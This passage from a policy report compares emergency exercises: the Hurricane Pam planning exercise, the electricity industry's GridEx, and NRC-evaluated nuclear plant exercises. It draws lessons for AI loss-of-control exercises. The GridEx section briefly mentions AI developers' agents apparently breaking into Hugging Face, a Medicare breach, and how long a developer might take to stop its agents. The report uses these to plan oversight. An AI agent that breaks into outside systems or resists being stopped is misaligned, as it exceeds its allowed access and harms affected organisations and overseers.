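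FEMA's director, Michael Brown, became interested after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, when his head of response told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill even more people. IEM published the combined drafts in January 2005. Louisiana meanwhile rewrote its general emergency plan to match the federal one. Fontenot intended to bring together the agencies responsible for each part of the Pam plan to find and close its gaps, but he left the state government in May before doing so.

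The next workshop, in late July 2005, covered transport. Participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but were "less than 10% done" with the buses. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and it had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The group wrote a timeline under which 600 buses and 1,200 drivers would be in place 50 hours before landfall, with "Local/State/Federal" written beside the buses.

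This entry did not assign responsibility for providing the buses. At the hearing, FEMA's Wayne Fairley said that responsibility had been clear to him, and that the parishes would supply what they could, the state would add to it, and FEMA would cover the rest. But nobody had written down how many buses each would provide. Fontenot added that the federal government would not have had the authority to hand over buses 50 hours before landfall, because the President would not yet have declared an emergency. The number of buses was also in doubt. A FEMA transport supervisor had calculated that 5,000 a day were needed.

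The last workshop, on medical care, ended on 24 August. IEM hurriedly sent FEMA a draft transport plan on 27 August. Katrina made landfall on the morning of 29 August, so by the plan's schedule the buses should have been in place by the early hours of 27 August, the same day FEMA received the plan.

### The forecast against the event

Most of the Katrina figures below come from Beriwal's testimony in January 2006, when some of the counts were still provisional. Her company had made the forecast. The flooding figures come from the House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006).

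| | Pam's forecast | Katrina in Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding | 10 to 20 feet over most of New Orleans; water tops the levees | 80 percent of the city, up to 20 feet deep; water tops some levees and breaks through others |
| Share of people who leave beforehand | 36 percent | 80 to 90 percent |
| People rescued or needing evacuation afterwards | 200,000 to 300,000 need evacuation | 60,000 to 100,000 rescued |
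| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| People who lose electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100, with 3,000 to 4,000 people missing in January 2006 |

The forecast of physical damage was impressive, though its accuracy on the number of buildings destroyed depends on which figure one uses. FEMA's press release, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), gave 500,000 to 600,000, more than twice Beriwal's figure.

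Evacuation by car went far better than Pam's planners had expected. Beriwal mostly credited the weather forecasters and the media, and New Orleans had also issued its first mandatory evacuation order since at least the 1980s. The higher evacuation rate explains only part of the gap between Pam's projected deaths and Katrina's actual toll. Pam's figures imply that about 5 percent of those who stayed behind would die. At that rate, roughly 10,000 to 19,000 people would have died even if 80 to 90 percent had evacuated. Katrina passed some 12 to 15 miles east of the city, which probably saved many lives, and Pam's forecast may also have overstated how deadly the flood would be.

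The most clearly predicted problem was that many people had no transport. In 2002, a FEMA study estimated their number at about 100,000, and participants in the July 2005 workshop spent much of their time on the problem. After Katrina, rescued people waited for days on dry ground without food or water because there were no buses to take them away.

Shelter was also short, as predicted in the exercise. An earlier planning paper had assumed that 600,000 people would leave the city and that perhaps 90 percent of them would need long-term shelter while crews pumped out the water. People who could not leave went to the Superdome, a football stadium that a city document had named as the refuge of last resort, and the wind tore away part of its roof. Shelters were overcrowded and ran low on food and water.

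Pam's medical planning had mixed results. Participants had designed temporary medical stations where staff would examine rescued people and decide who needed treatment first. They expected to need three. Two opened as planned, and New Orleans airport effectively became the third. But the participants had not worked out how to move patients from flooded hospitals and nursing homes. In an email at 5.30 on the morning of landfall, federal operations staff acknowledged that this part of the plan was unfinished.

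Search and rescue crews used an idea from the workshops called the "lily pad", in which one group takes people from rooftops to the nearest dry land and another takes them on to a medical station or shelter. The first step saved thousands of people, but the second often failed for lack of vehicles. Crews also needed boats. The day before landfall, a FEMA official refused a request for 300 rubber rafts, according to EHS Today's *Senators Question Katrina Search-and-Rescue Efforts* (2006).

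Command was the weakest part of the response. The House Select Bipartisan Committee concluded that "because everybody was in charge, nobody was in charge". Exercise players in Denver had found a similar problem in 2000. Federal officials waited for requests from local officials, who were overwhelmed and could not always send them. Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, could communicate so little that some people did not learn he was alive until three weeks after the storm.

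Pam's scenario included incapacitated local responders. Yet the workshops assigned tasks without trying to change anyone's legal authority, so the plans still relied on those responders to ask for help first. Nobody at the workshops seems to have resolved this contradiction.

### Did the exercise fail?

The Hurricane Pam exercise was useful as a way to write plans. It produced a usable draft in eight days, after five years in which the state and FEMA had produced none. A year after officials spent a week planning for a flooded New Orleans, thousands of people waited on rooftops and highways during Katrina, and St. Amant and Fontenot agreed at the hearing that no level of government was ready after Pam for a catastrophic hurricane. But the exercise was never meant to show that they were ready.

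A more common view is that the exercise worked and governments did not follow it up. The bus entry and the $15,000 support this, as does the work of federal staff during the storm. On the night before 28 August, when the shift at FEMA's national coordination centre should have been carrying out the Pam plan, it was still reading the draft and finding federal tasks that nobody had started. Brown recalled that "the Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere".

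But follow-up alone would not have solved everything. The organisers had cut pre-storm evacuation from the agenda, and the people who could have settled who was in command were absent. More workshops with the same participants would probably have lengthened the draft without filling its gaps.

Other evidence suggests that Pam improved parts of the response. The medical stations and the lily-pad method are the best examples, and the Louisiana National Guard used lessons from Pam when it distributed food and water. St. Amant's parish delivered an evacuation guide to every home about a month before the storm, and he credited the exercise. Beriwal estimated that responders used about 75 percent of Pam's ideas, though she called her count "non-scientific" and had a commercial interest in the answer.

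The state's traffic plan is a weaker example of Pam's influence. Pam's organisers had left evacuation largely to existing plans, so most of the credit probably belongs elsewhere. Rescuers would presumably have used boats without Pam as well. The workshops added an agreed idea of where to take people after rescuing them, which worked only when there was transport.

The second view fits the evidence best. Pam improved medical care and rescue, but only to a limited extent. It helped most where responders could act on an idea themselves, such as setting up a medical station, and least where several governments first had to agree on who would pay for something or give an order, as with the buses.

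### Who came, who judged and what the public learned

Participation was voluntary. Parish emergency managers chose whom to bring, and the building could hold few more than the 300 people who came. The governor, the mayor of New Orleans and FEMA's director did not take part. Mark Wallace, a FEMA official who helped design the exercise, told Senate investigators that participants could have reached binding agreements if those officials had been in the room. The TOPOFF exercises, despite their faults, did include governors and cabinet secretaries.

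State planners, the National Weather Service and IEM wrote the scenario, and local officials checked whether it was believable. Nobody formally evaluated the performance, so no evaluator could point out that a task had three possible owners. The findings went into draft plans, but there was no improvement plan. There was no thorough evaluation until Congress did one after the flood.

FEMA's press release on the exercise described the winds, the flooding and the ruined buildings but, as AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017) points out, did not include the most alarming figure, the estimated number of deaths. After Katrina, Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) told readers that they could not be expected to have heard of Pam unless they worked for FEMA or lived in Louisiana. Members of the House Committee on Government Reform (2005) had to write to the Secretary of Homeland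 Security on 9 September, eleven days after landfall, to ask for the plans.

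## GridEx, the electricity industry's own exercise

The electricity industry has held its own exercise, GridEx, every second November since 2011. GridEx has a permanent staff and steady funding, whereas Louisiana's planners waited years for FEMA money to hold the Hurricane Pam exercise once. For two days, utilities across North America respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the power grid. Senior executives then meet government officials for a separate tabletop exercise.

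The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs GridEx through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which also collects threat reports from utilities and warns other utilities. NERC is a non-profit company that writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the power stations and high-voltage lines that feed local networks. Its jurisdiction covers everyone who uses, owns or operates that system, which serves nearly 400 million people, according to congressional testimony by Ball (2025), the head of the E-ISAC. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and NERC can fine companies that break them.

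NERC raises most of its budget by charging the companies that supply electricity to customers, who ultimately pay through their bills. GridEx therefore doesn't rely, as the National Level Exercises do, on FEMA staff who are also needed for hurricanes. Utilities provide their own planners and players, which may be the main cost of taking part for a small company.

### Why utilities join

No standard requires utilities to take part in GridEx, but two require them to test their plans for responding to a cyberattack. CIP-008 requires a test at least every 15 months, and CIP-003, which covers less critical sites, requires one at least every 36 months. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025), an article for other utilities by the head of security and compliance at a North Dakota power cooperative, explains that taking part in GridEx can help a company meet both requirements.

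The regulator thus requires testing but lets each company choose the form of the test. A utility that expects to do badly in GridEx can stay out, but it must then devise its own test, which is often more work than joining. GridEx runs every 24 months, which is often enough for the 36-month rule but not for the 15-month one, so the E-ISAC also offers smaller packages that utilities can use in the years between.

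Companies also join to see how others would react. Kentucky's association of electric cooperatives hosted a broadcast exercise during GridEx in 2025, and its chief technology officer said afterwards that staff rarely have time to check whether they would respond to an emergency the way others would. This matters to grid operators because a failure in one company's network can spread to its neighbours within seconds.

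### One scenario, hundreds of versions

The E-ISAC writes a common scenario and a master list of injects, and planners at each utility adapt them to their own network. If the common scenario has drones attack a transformer station, for example, a planner can choose which of the company's stations is attacked. Jesse Sythe did this work at Eversource, a utility in New England, from the second GridEx to the sixth. He wrote injects, built matching scenarios for the control room's simulator and drew up the action items afterwards. The exercise uses a simulator because the real grid has to keep running. Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026) reports that Sythe has managed the whole program at the E-ISAC since 2022 and that registration is already open for the next exercise, in 2027.

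Local adaptation makes the exercise realistic. Operators learn more from restoring power to their own city, using their own company's procedures, than from working with a generic map. But local adaptation also makes results hard to compare, because each planner decides how severe the scenario is. Graham advises small utilities to use only the injects that fit their systems. That is sensible, but a planner could also leave out the one attack that the company couldn't handle.

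In 2025 the E-ISAC added two simpler options. "GridEx-in-a-Box" contains shortened event lists for one physical and one cyber scenario, so a small team can run its own exercise. The other is a tabletop exercise consisting of a slide deck and facilitator notes.

### How many take part

The organisers and the press have measured participation in two ways, by organisations and by individuals.

| Exercise | Organisations | People |
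|---|---|---|
| GridEx IV, 2017 | About 450 | More than 6,500 |
| GridEx V, 2019 | Not given | 7,000 |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | About 250 | More than 15,000 |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | More than 370 | Not given |

The 2017 and 2019 figures come from Daily Energy Insider, a trade news site, and the 2023 figures from NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. They are hard to reconcile, since they imply an average of about 14 people per organisation in 2017 and about 60 in 2023. Companies may have involved more of their staff, but the number of people is almost certainly an estimate, because each utility runs its own part of the exercise and the E-ISAC cannot see who takes part.

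The number of organisations is firmer, though it depends on what counts as an organisation. The 2017 total included government agencies, and Tucker reported in *AF Installation Cyberattack Plans tested during national grid exercise* that 32 Air Force installations took part that year. For its 2025 map of participants, NERC counted a company operating in several states once, at its headquarters.

The American Public Power Association (2025) reported 48 percent growth between the last two exercises. That comparison is probably sound, because the same team produced both figures two years apart. But the 2025 total was still below the 2017 total, so the growth may only have reversed part of an earlier decline.

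Small utilities have long been underrepresented in GridEx. *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* (2025), from the cooperatives' national association, NRECA, reports that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70 percent in 2025. The number of electric cooperatives, which are mostly rural and owned by their customers, rose from 35 to 77, but NRECA has nearly 900 members, so more than nine in ten did not take part. NRECA also broadcast a five-hour tabletop exercise in which a fictional cooperative, Uncanny Valley REA, worked through the scenario, and another 140 people from cooperatives watched. Watching is an easy way to start, but it doesn't test a cooperative's own emergency plan.

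### The exercises of 2023 and 2025

In the November 2023 exercise, players had to restore the grid after a severe simulated cyber and physical attack. Utilities, gas and telecommunications companies, and the US and Canadian governments took part. The executives' tabletop exercise produced recommendations for keeping voice and data links working, coordinating better with federal governments in a large crisis, and running the system when electricity markets are down for a long time. In much of North America, markets determine which power stations run and what they earn, so if the market's computers fail, operators need another way to choose the stations, and someone has to settle the bills later.

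The 2025 exercise, on 18 and 19 November, simulated a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. The executives met on 20 November. NERC published its report on 2 March 2026, less than four months after the exercise. Agencies that took part in the last TOPOFF exercise were still waiting for its report after 17 months.

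The most concrete finding concerned drones. In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Players found that government agencies had issued differing guidance on which laws apply to detecting drones and which equipment a utility may use. Utility Dive, another trade publication, explains that US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brings one down risks penalties. Utilities can watch the air traffic around their sites, but in practice they touch a drone only after it has landed, which a NERC spokeswoman called "often too late".

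Threat Beat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces three of the report's recommendations:

- The US and Canadian governments should work with industry to identify technology that utilities may legally use against drones, and clarify what help the government can give.
- Military bases should work with the industry towards a shared picture of how much they depend on the grid.
- The reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid in each region, should improve their communications with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of chief executives that deals with the federal government in a crisis.

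### Following one recommendation

Communication comes up in every exercise whose findings are easy to trace. The 2017 report recommended better information sharing. In 2019, NERC listed improved communication among the objectives it had met. Yet the 2023 exercise led to a recommendation on voice and data links, and the 2025 exercise led to the recommendation on reliability coordinators and chief executives.

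These are partly different problems. Keeping a telephone line working after an attack is an engineering task, whereas the 2025 recommendation is about people who may have working telephones but no settled way to use them in a continental emergency. So the sequence doesn't show that utilities ignored the same advice four times, though it makes NERC's 2019 claim of success look premature.

In September 2026 the Department of Energy announced a month of drills in backup communications, based on lessons from GridEx and from its own exercise series (*Connected Under Pressure*, 2026). Each organisation lists four ways of making contact in order of preference, for example with mobile phones first and radio last. It then tries to reach at least two partners at an agreed time. The drill takes about 15 minutes and needs no scenario.

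The test is a modest response to several years of findings, but a sensible one, because it checks a single function cheaply. Its main weakness is that the time is agreed in advance, so partners will be sitting beside the radio when the call comes, and in a real blackout they may not be. The department's announcement doesn't ask participants to report their results, so the department may never learn how many calls failed.

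The speed of progress on other recommendations seems to depend on who had to act. Earlier reports had called for more small utilities and more Canadian participants, an E-ISAC official told SecurityWeek (2025). The E-ISAC could on its own make the exercise easier to join, and both groups grew in 2025. Measures against drones require government action. A US defence law signed in December 2025 gave state and local police more power to detect and stop drones, but Congress passed it before NERC's report came out, and a utility would presumably still have to call the police.

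NERC can urge the governments it advises to act, but it has no authority over them. After the 2023 exercise, the executives met again in late March to agree on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC drew up a plan for carrying them out. Sythe's job includes following up on the recommendations, but he can't compel a federal department to clarify its drone guidance.

### An industry that sets its own test

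Utilities report on their own performance, and NERC evaluates the exercise as a whole. NERC concluded that the 2019 exercise had met six of its seven objectives. But those six included exercising incident response plans and gathering lessons learned, which the organisers more or less achieve by holding the exercise. The objective they missed, getting more suppliers to take part, was one of the few that depended on other organisations.

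The industry also writes the scenario, which helps because few outsiders know how to design a realistic grid failure. Liberty Eclipse, an annual exercise that the Department of Energy sponsors on Plum Island, off New York, uses an attack team instead. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* describes how a national laboratory researcher led a team that designed attacks based on current intelligence, including a stealthy one by skilled intruders. Utility staff then defend equipment that closely resembles their own. A utility planner who adapts GridEx may avoid the company's known weak points, which an attack team would look for.

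GridEx's choice of subject may also make the industry look better. In March 2026 NERC's chief executive told Congress that the central challenge for reliability was demand for electricity growing faster than supply (Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*). A scenario about a cold night with too few power stations would raise questions about the companies' own decisions, whereas a foreign attack makes the utility a victim. Defenders could fairly answer that security is the E-ISAC's job and that NERC deals with winter shortages elsewhere, though an exercise that combined the two would be harder and more realistic.

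Similarly, two of the three recommendations that Threat Beat reproduces are addressed to governments or the military. The complaint about drones is well founded, but a finding from a national exercise also helps the trade association of investor-owned utilities argue for changing the law so that its members can intercept drones.

The public could learn more from GridEx than it does. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the latest report contains the scenario, participation figures, observations, recommendations and plans for 2027. That list does not include ratings of utilities, even anonymous ones.

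The industry responds that people are more honest when nobody can punish them. NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff, so operators who discover that their emergency telephone list is five years out of date can admit it without risking a fine. This is a good reason to withhold company names but a poor one to withhold totals. For example, NERC could report how many of the 370 organisations reached their reliability coordinator within an hour, which would not embarrass any single company. Outsiders also cannot check whether the protection leads to admissions, because the admissions stay private.

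Even so, GridEx is more open than the government's program. The E-ISAC's website has public reports on every GridEx, so a reader can at least see which subjects come up again. FEMA does not publish the results of its recent National Level Exercises.

### What AI developers would need to copy it

AI companies could adopt GridEx's format now. Each developer would adapt a common scenario to its own systems, which would suit an industry whose members don't want to show one another how their models run. But GridEx depends on things that utilities had before the exercises began, the first of which is a shared information centre.

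When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. A centre like the E-ISAC could have asked every developer on the first day to search its test runs for traffic to Hugging Face, which might have saved up to four days. It would also have had a contact in Canberra for the Medicare breach. The nearest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. The Forum would need staff on call at night and a way to include companies like Hugging Face, which are more likely than its members to report a break-in.

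Utilities also share operating practices. NERC's standards define three levels of energy emergency, and at the third a grid operator is cutting off customers or about to. An inject that announces level three therefore means the same thing in Ontario and Texas. AI developers have no such scale, so players at one company could treat an inject as a nuisance while players at another treat the same inject as a crisis. They would have to agree on definitions first, and those definitions might be the most useful product of an early exercise.

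The third thing is a regulator. Without CIP-008, GridEx would depend on goodwill, and companies under commercial pressure could skip it. A similar rule for AI could require each frontier developer to test its loss-of-control plan every 15 months. An industry exercise could be one way to meet the requirement, provided the regulator could see the results.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in an AI exercise. A utility is hard to identify among GridEx's 370 organisations, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and readers of an anonymous report would soon guess which one had taken, say, nine hours to stop its agents. A loss-of-control exercise needs cloud companies, model hosts and large customers anyway, and including them would make developers somewhat harder to identify.

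## Emergency exercises that nuclear power plants must pass

Utilities can choose whether to join GridEx, and those that do report on their own performance. The owner of an American nuclear power plant, by contrast, must hold an emergency exercise every two years in front of federal inspectors, and a new plant cannot run at full power until it has held one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, judges the company's performance, and FEMA judges that of the surrounding states and counties.

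### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before operators stopped it, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, but officials handled the threat to the public badly. Two days later, a helicopter took a high radiation reading above the plant's stack. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff near Washington thought the reading had been taken outside the site and advised the state to evacuate. Governor Richard Thornburgh first told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left. The counties had evacuation plans only out to about five miles, and they spent the weekend writing plans for ten and twenty miles.

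A presidential commission recommended that autumn that no new plant should get an operating licence until FEMA had approved the state's emergency plan. The NRC changed its rules the following August in *Emergency Planning* (1980), which set a test that is still in force. Under *Emergency plans*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC may not issue an initial operating licence without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken". The NRC judges this from FEMA's findings about state and local plans and its own review of the company's plan. One of the sixteen standards for these plans requires periodic exercises, regular drills and the correction of any faults they reveal.

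The NRC does not repeat this finding when it renews a licence. Plants already running face pressure from another rule. If serious faults in emergency preparedness remain four months after the NRC has identified them, the agency must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

### What the rules require

Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities*, sets out the detailed duties. Before a plant's first full-power licence, the company, the state and the local governments must hold a full-participation exercise, which deploys enough people and equipment to show that the plans work. After that, the company and the governments within about ten miles must each exercise their plans every two years. The public doesn't have to take part.

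Exercise participants use the same four emergency levels: notification of unusual events, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each level has measurable triggers, such as the pressure inside the reactor building. The company agrees on these triggers with state and local officials in advance and reviews them with the officials every year. Once instruments show that a trigger has been passed, operators have 15 minutes to declare the emergency, then another 15 to notify the state and counties. The rule bars them from using the first 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. Under such a rule, the staff of the fictional AI developer could not have justified waiting for a "confirmed" incident.

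Over each eight-year cycle, a plant's scenarios must include:

- an armed attack on the site;
- an accident that releases no radiation, or too little to require any protection of the public;
- an emergency that begins at one of the two highest levels or reaches it quickly;
- the plant's strategies for coping when an explosion or fire has destroyed a large part of it;
- outside crews and equipment working alongside plant staff.

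The exercises include an accident without a radioactive release because staff who see a release in every exercise may come to expect one and order an unnecessary evacuation.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The company's planners write the scenario and send it to the NRC at least 60 days ahead. Inspectors compare it with the exercises and drills of the previous two years, and the NRC tells them to note whether the company is repeating entire scenarios. FEMA can also object.

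According to NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), inspectors concentrate on four tasks during the exercise: classifying the emergency, notifying the governments, estimating the radiation dose, and recommending protective action, such as evacuating the area downwind. They also watch for controllers who prompt the players, because a hint can hide a weakness.

Suppose the exercise simulates a broken cooling pipe. At 8.20 the instruments show a leak large enough for an alert, and the shift manager declares one at 8.31. The company reaches the state at 8.40 but doesn't reach one county until 8.49 because the county's telephone number has changed. At 10.05 the readings pass the trigger for a general emergency. The emergency director waits to see whether a repair will work and declares the emergency at 10.27, seven minutes late. At noon the wind shifts, and the staff recommend evacuating the wrong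 district.

The company then critiques its own performance. The inspectors may not reveal the weaknesses they saw until the critique is complete and senior managers have approved it, even if the company has already reached the same view. In this invented case, the company identifies the late declaration and the wrong district but attributes the slow call to bad luck. The inspectors can now raise both the out-of-date telephone list, which the company could have prevented, and the company's failure to identify it. This is a better test than a score alone, because inspectors visit occasionally and the company has to notice its own faults the rest of the time.

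The NRC grades each failure by its safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. FEMA grades the governments' failures separately. Its most serious grade, a Level 1 finding, means that the failure puts the protection of the public in doubt.

The NRC can order a remedial exercise if the first one did not show that staff have kept their key skills. This can happen even if staff did not perform poorly, for example because the exercise reused most of a scenario they had recently practised or gave them no chance to show a skill. The governments take part as far as necessary to show that they have corrected their own faults. FEMA's rules, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, make a named official responsible for certifying that the state has done so.

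At the next exercise, inspectors check whether old weaknesses have returned. The NRC warns them not to treat one repeated mistake as proof that a correction failed, or one good performance by a well-drilled team as proof that it worked. No one checked the TOPOFF exercises for recurring weaknesses.

### The drill performance indicator

The NRC also tracks each plant with a number called Drill and Exercise Performance. The formula comes from an industry guideline that the NRC uses, and it has long been:

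> Indicator = 100 × (classifications, notifications and protective action recommendations that were both timely and accurate) ÷ (all opportunities to make them), over the last eight quarters

A result of 90 percent or more is rated green. A result below 90 percent is white, which brings extra inspection, and a result below 70 percent is yellow. There is no red level.

The hypothetical exercise has ten opportunities. The alert and the site area emergency each require a classification and a notification. The general emergency requires both, plus a recommendation to the governments and a notification of that recommendation. The change of wind requires another recommendation and notification. The staff miss three of the ten opportunities.

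Before the exercise, the plant had succeeded in 144 of 150 opportunities, or 96 percent. The staff succeeded in 7 of the exercise's 10 opportunities, which lowered the plant's rate to 94.4 percent (151 of 160), still green. If they had missed all ten, the rate would have been exactly 90 percent (144 of 160), which is also green.

The indicator is therefore a poor measure of any single exercise, though inspectors would obviously act on one in which staff got everything wrong. It is more useful for detecting slow decline. The company counts its own successes, and inspectors check the count. In the year between exercises, inspectors also watch three smaller activities. According to the NRC, they give priority to activities that count toward the indicators.

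### Two disputes over licences

In July 1982 the NRC amended its rules so that exercises would no longer be part of the decision to license a plant. Exercises usually took place shortly before a plant opened, so disputes over the results could delay the opening. The change also prevented opponents from challenging an exercise at a licensing hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, because the Atomic Energy Act entitles people affected by a licence to a hearing on the issues that matter to the decision. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the group, ruling that the NRC could not rely on exercises to judge whether a plant was ready while refusing to hear evidence about them.

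The NRC restored the earlier rule in 1985, but it later allowed challenges only when an exercise revealed a "fundamental flaw" in the plan. A plan without enough drivers might have such a flaw, but a driver getting lost would not count as one.

The dispute over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, tested this. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the plant and refused to help plan for an emergency. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own plan, which had its employees do jobs such as directing traffic. It exercised the plan in February 1986 without the state or the county. Two months later, FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned rather than remove a statement from the exercise report. The statement said that FEMA could not give reasonable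 assurance that the public would be safe without the participation of those governments. NRC licensing boards then ruled that the exercise had been too limited and had revealed fundamental flaws.

Meanwhile the NRC changed the standard. In November 1987 it adopted what its page *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications* calls the "Realism Rule". Under the rule, if governments refuse to take part, the company may submit its own plan, and the NRC may presume that in a real emergency officials would do their best and generally follow it. The company held a second exercise in June 1988 and received a full-power licence in April 1989. By then it had agreed with the state to close Shoreham, which never operated commercially. It sold the plant to a public authority for one dollar.

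The exercises had legal force because the plant needed a licence, whereas AI developers do not need one. But the regulator could not make the state and county take part, and when they refused, it changed what it would accept. The presumption that local officials would respond to a real accident is plausible, since no sheriff would ignore one because of a county resolution, but it is a weak substitute for an exercise. A willing sheriff may still not know which roads to close, and the Denver and New Orleans exercises showed how often well-meaning officials get in one another's way.

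### Force-on-force exercises

Plants must also be able to defend themselves against attackers, which the NRC has tested since 1991 with force-on-force exercises. In these, a trained team mounts a mock assault on the plant and its guards try to stop it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the interval between exercises went from eight years to three, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and a 2005 law made three years the maximum. The law also requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

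Unlike the emergency exercises, these have an opponent who wants the plant's staff to fail. An NRC staff background paper on the program describes how the inspection has worked. Inspectors spend a week at the plant, studying its defences and designing the attack. The mock attackers rehearse for two weeks, during which the company can object to anything it considers unrealistic. In the final week both sides fight with blanks and laser equipment that records hits. The attackers target a chosen set of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor's core or the spent fuel. The exercise is rated "ineffective" if they destroy or disable all of it, "effective" if the guards protect it, and "indeterminate" if an anomaly distorts the exercise too much to judge.

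To guard against conflicts of interest, the NRC has relied on a separate attack team, standard equipment that it provides, and scenarios that it writes. The attack team is not fully separate from the industry, because the industry's trade association manages one of the two teams and two companies that own plants manage the other, though inspectors and military special operations advisers supervise them. Even so, NRC teams still find guards who fail despite many earlier inspections, and the staff say that a review of documents would not reveal some of these weaknesses.

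In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners changed the program. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants may take a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the results will focus on learning and correcting weaknesses and will no longer use the labels "effective" and "ineffective." After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running the exercises and observe one run by the company instead.

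Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that involving companies would make scenarios more realistic because they know their plants best, and that the labels had encouraged a win-or-lose mentality. He added that the NRC would still choose the target. His point about the labels has some merit, since guards who expect a failing grade have a reason to argue about the rules instead of studying how the attackers got in. But according to the staff's own background paper, the NRC does not use any of the three protections when it watches a company's exercise. Unless it designs replacements by 2028, it will be observing tests that companies have largely designed themselves.

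The staff also warned, in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. They recommended two per inspection, but the commissioners kept one. Each inspection now takes 393 hours. The staff expect that to fall to between 144 and 208 hours with two exercises, and to about 32 hours less than that with one. For the entire security inspection program, Nuclear News reported a fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The industry is developing a scoring system that would cap how difficult an attack can be.

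### Smaller zones and fewer inspections

The force-on-force changes are part of an overhaul of the NRC that President Trump ordered in May 2025. Emergency exercises have changed less so far. Under the procedure that took effect in July 2026, inspectors still spend 80 to 85 hours on each exercise, which takes place every two years. However, the NRC is cutting routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent and moving three emergency preparedness inspections from an annual to a two-year schedule, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

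A larger change began earlier, with the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). Small modular reactors hold less fuel than a conventional plant, so an accident would probably release less radiation. Their owners can choose a performance-based framework, in which they show in drills and exercises that they can respond effectively, without having to follow every detailed requirement written for large plants. The size of the emergency zone depends on the dose people might receive, rather than being fixed at about ten miles. If the zone ends at the plant's fence, the federal requirements for state and local emergency plans do not apply, and the NRC does not need FEMA's findings on those plans before it issues a licence.

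In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to open this approach to all types of reactor. It plans to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The approach is reasonable where the dose really would be small. But the dose estimate would also determine whether the surrounding counties hold exercises, so if it were too low, the mistake would go unnoticed and the counties would not have rehearsed a response.

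### Predictable scenarios and high scores

Critics complain that staff learn what to expect in an exercise. For years the typical scenario moved through the four levels in order and ended in a large release, all within a working day. The NRC accepted the criticism in *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), which introduced the eight-year cycle and the armed attack scenario. The required variety helps, but each company still writes its own scenarios, and staff can guess a good deal when five elements are spread over eight years. Players also usually know the date, which was a drawback of the later TOPOFF exercises too.

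High scores are harder to interpret. Few plants have fallen below 90 percent on the drill indicator. In the NRC's broader 2025 assessment, which also covers safety and security, 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC sees the small number of findings in areas such as emergency preparedness as a sign of good practice and a reason to inspect less.

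Practice probably explains much of the good results. Crews that have classified simulated accidents for years should be quick at it, and the 15-minute limits are hard to manipulate. But the indicator counts only three well-practised tasks, averages them over two years and treats a declaration after two minutes the same as one after fourteen. It can show that a plant meets a minimum standard, but not which plants would cope best with an accident nobody had planned for. Publishing the median time to declare an emergency would reveal more, at almost no cost. Inspectors may also find few problems because companies keep their standards up when they expect inspections. If so, the cuts could gradually remove that incentive. In the force-on-force exercises, opponents looking for weaknesses kept finding them.

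### Who takes part and what the public sees

| | Emergency exercises | Force-on-force until 2028 | Force-on-force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The company; states and counties can refuse | The company | The company |
| Who writes the scenario | The company, with NRC and FEMA review | The NRC, or the company with NRC approval | The company; the NRC picks the target |
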